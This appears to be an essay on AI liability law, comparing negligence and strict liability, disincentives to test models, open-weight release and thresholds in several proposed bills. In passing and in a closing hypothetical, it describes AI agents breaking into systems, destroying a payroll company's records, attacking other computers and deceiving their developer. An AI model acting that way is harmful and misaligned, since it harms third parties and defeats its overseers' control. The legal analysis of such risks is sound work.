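*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence over strict liability, partly because much of the benefit from AI goes to people other than its developer. Suppose releasing a model would create $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer could collect $2 billion, and cause $3 billion in expected harm even with reasonable care. Society would gain $7 billion. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release the model, but a developer liable only for carelessness would release it. The figures are invented, and a court could hardly estimate the real ones for a new model. Strict liability at least leaves the estimate to the developer, which knows the model best.

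Ramakrishnan also proposes two changes to negligence law for cases where a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Developers' duty of care would extend to financial and emotional injury, and claimants could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. Both changes would help the supplier, which lost only money and has no figures on how often agents delete strangers' records.

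Ramakrishnan's more troubling argument is that any liability imposed after a harm gives developers a reason not to investigate how their models might fail or disclose what they find. Society depends on them to discover these risks. But if a company tests for a dangerous tendency and finds one, it has created evidence against itself. If it never runs the test, a claimant may be unable to show that anyone could have known about the danger.

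OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in partly fits this argument. The company published a detailed account in August, lawsuits followed, and California's attorney general says it then gave his office little that was not already public. But a company may withhold documents for other reasons, and OpenAI published the August account despite the risk.

Supporters of strict liability reasonably reply that making developers pay for harm whether or not they knew of the danger gives them a financial reason to test their models. Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil are among the scholars who favour strict liability for AI. But a claimant must still prove that the developer's model caused the harm. A developer could therefore save money by not searching its logs, since outsiders may not trace the harm to it. It took four months for anyone outside OpenAI to connect the RubyGems attack to the company.

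Under negligence law, failing to test can itself be careless, but it is hard to prove what the missing test would have found. Catherine Sharkey's comparison with drug side effects suggests that lawsuits encourage testing, but a model's tendency to attack other computers may show up only in its developer's tests.

Another remedy is to protect companies that report incidents. American pilots who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment for it, which has helped investigators learn about dangers before they cause a crash. A similar rule for AI could stop claimants from using an incident report in court but still let them prove the same facts in other ways. It would probably work best for incidents that harmed nobody.

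Liability is also a weaker deterrent for catastrophes, because a company can lose only what it has. A company with $20 billion in assets would lose the same amount in a $20 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that the developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law also needs regulation in advance, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers are investigating the dangers. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would do roughly that.

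### Open weights

Broad liability could end open-weight release, in which a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can't see who runs the copies, restore safeguards that users remove, or recall a dangerous version. It also earns little from most of those users, so it would face liability while capturing even less of the model's benefit than other developers do. Insurers would struggle to price the risk of what strangers might do with the model.

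The strict liability bill would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the released model, or of models derived from it, for five years after release. A developer could therefore owe damages if someone else retrained its model to design a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's product bill, by contrast, stops treating the developer as the manufacturer once a third party has substantially altered the model.

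This need not end open-weight release altogether, because the bill does not cover developers that have never conducted a training run above the proposed 10²⁶ operations, or harm below the catastrophic thresholds. But a large company with a lot to lose might stop publishing its best models. Whether that would be bad depends on how dangerous the models are, since developers cannot recall a model after releasing it, which makes the release risky as well as the liability frightening.

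The bill may treat open-weight developers more leniently than others. Its general rule covers all catastrophic harm and, unlike the open-weight clause, has no five-year limit and does not mention foreseeability. A court would have to decide whether the clause replaces that rule or adds to it.

### New definitions, new boundaries

These laws avoid the old categories but depend on new ones. The Institute's leaflet describes a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill itself applies that threshold to the developer, who must have conducted at least one such training run. A small model from a large company can therefore count, while an identical model from a small company does not. The open-weight clause concerns a "high-capability AI model", but the bill only gives an exclusion for this term and doesn't define it. The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem by calling every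 AI system a product, but this means it also covers route planners.

Definitions of "catastrophic risk" also differ. New York's law counts only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, while the Great American AI Act draft had no such limit. Ten accidents that each caused $200 million in damage would therefore be catastrophic under the draft but not under New York's law. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

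Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and is testing it in-house. An agent running on the model gets into a payroll company's systems and destroys its records. Two million people are paid late, nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $950 million.

In New York, the developer would already have had to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. It would probably not have to report this accident, because the damage is $50 million below the reporting threshold, unless the model had deceived it in a way that the law covers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours. The MONITOR Act's licence requirement might not apply, since the developer had not tried to release the model. The draft SAFE AI Act would probably make the developer liable, because the agent took an unintended action against a third party.

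The strict liability bill would not apply unless a court considered payroll to be critical infrastructure. But if the same model destroyed another $60 million of property elsewhere eight months later, the year's total would reach $1.01 billion, and the payroll company could probably sue under the bill, although nothing about its own accident had changed. It would still have to persuade the court that destroyed records are "property", a question that also arises in product law.

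If the developer's largest training run had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the New York law, the July FRONTIER Act and the strict liability bill would not apply to the developer, however much damage its agent did. Officials can correct some of these boundaries more easily than judges can reclassify a chatbot. New York's law lets officials make rules, and California's requires regular recommendations on whether its definitions need updating. But the payroll company would still have to rely on the definition in force on the day of the accident.
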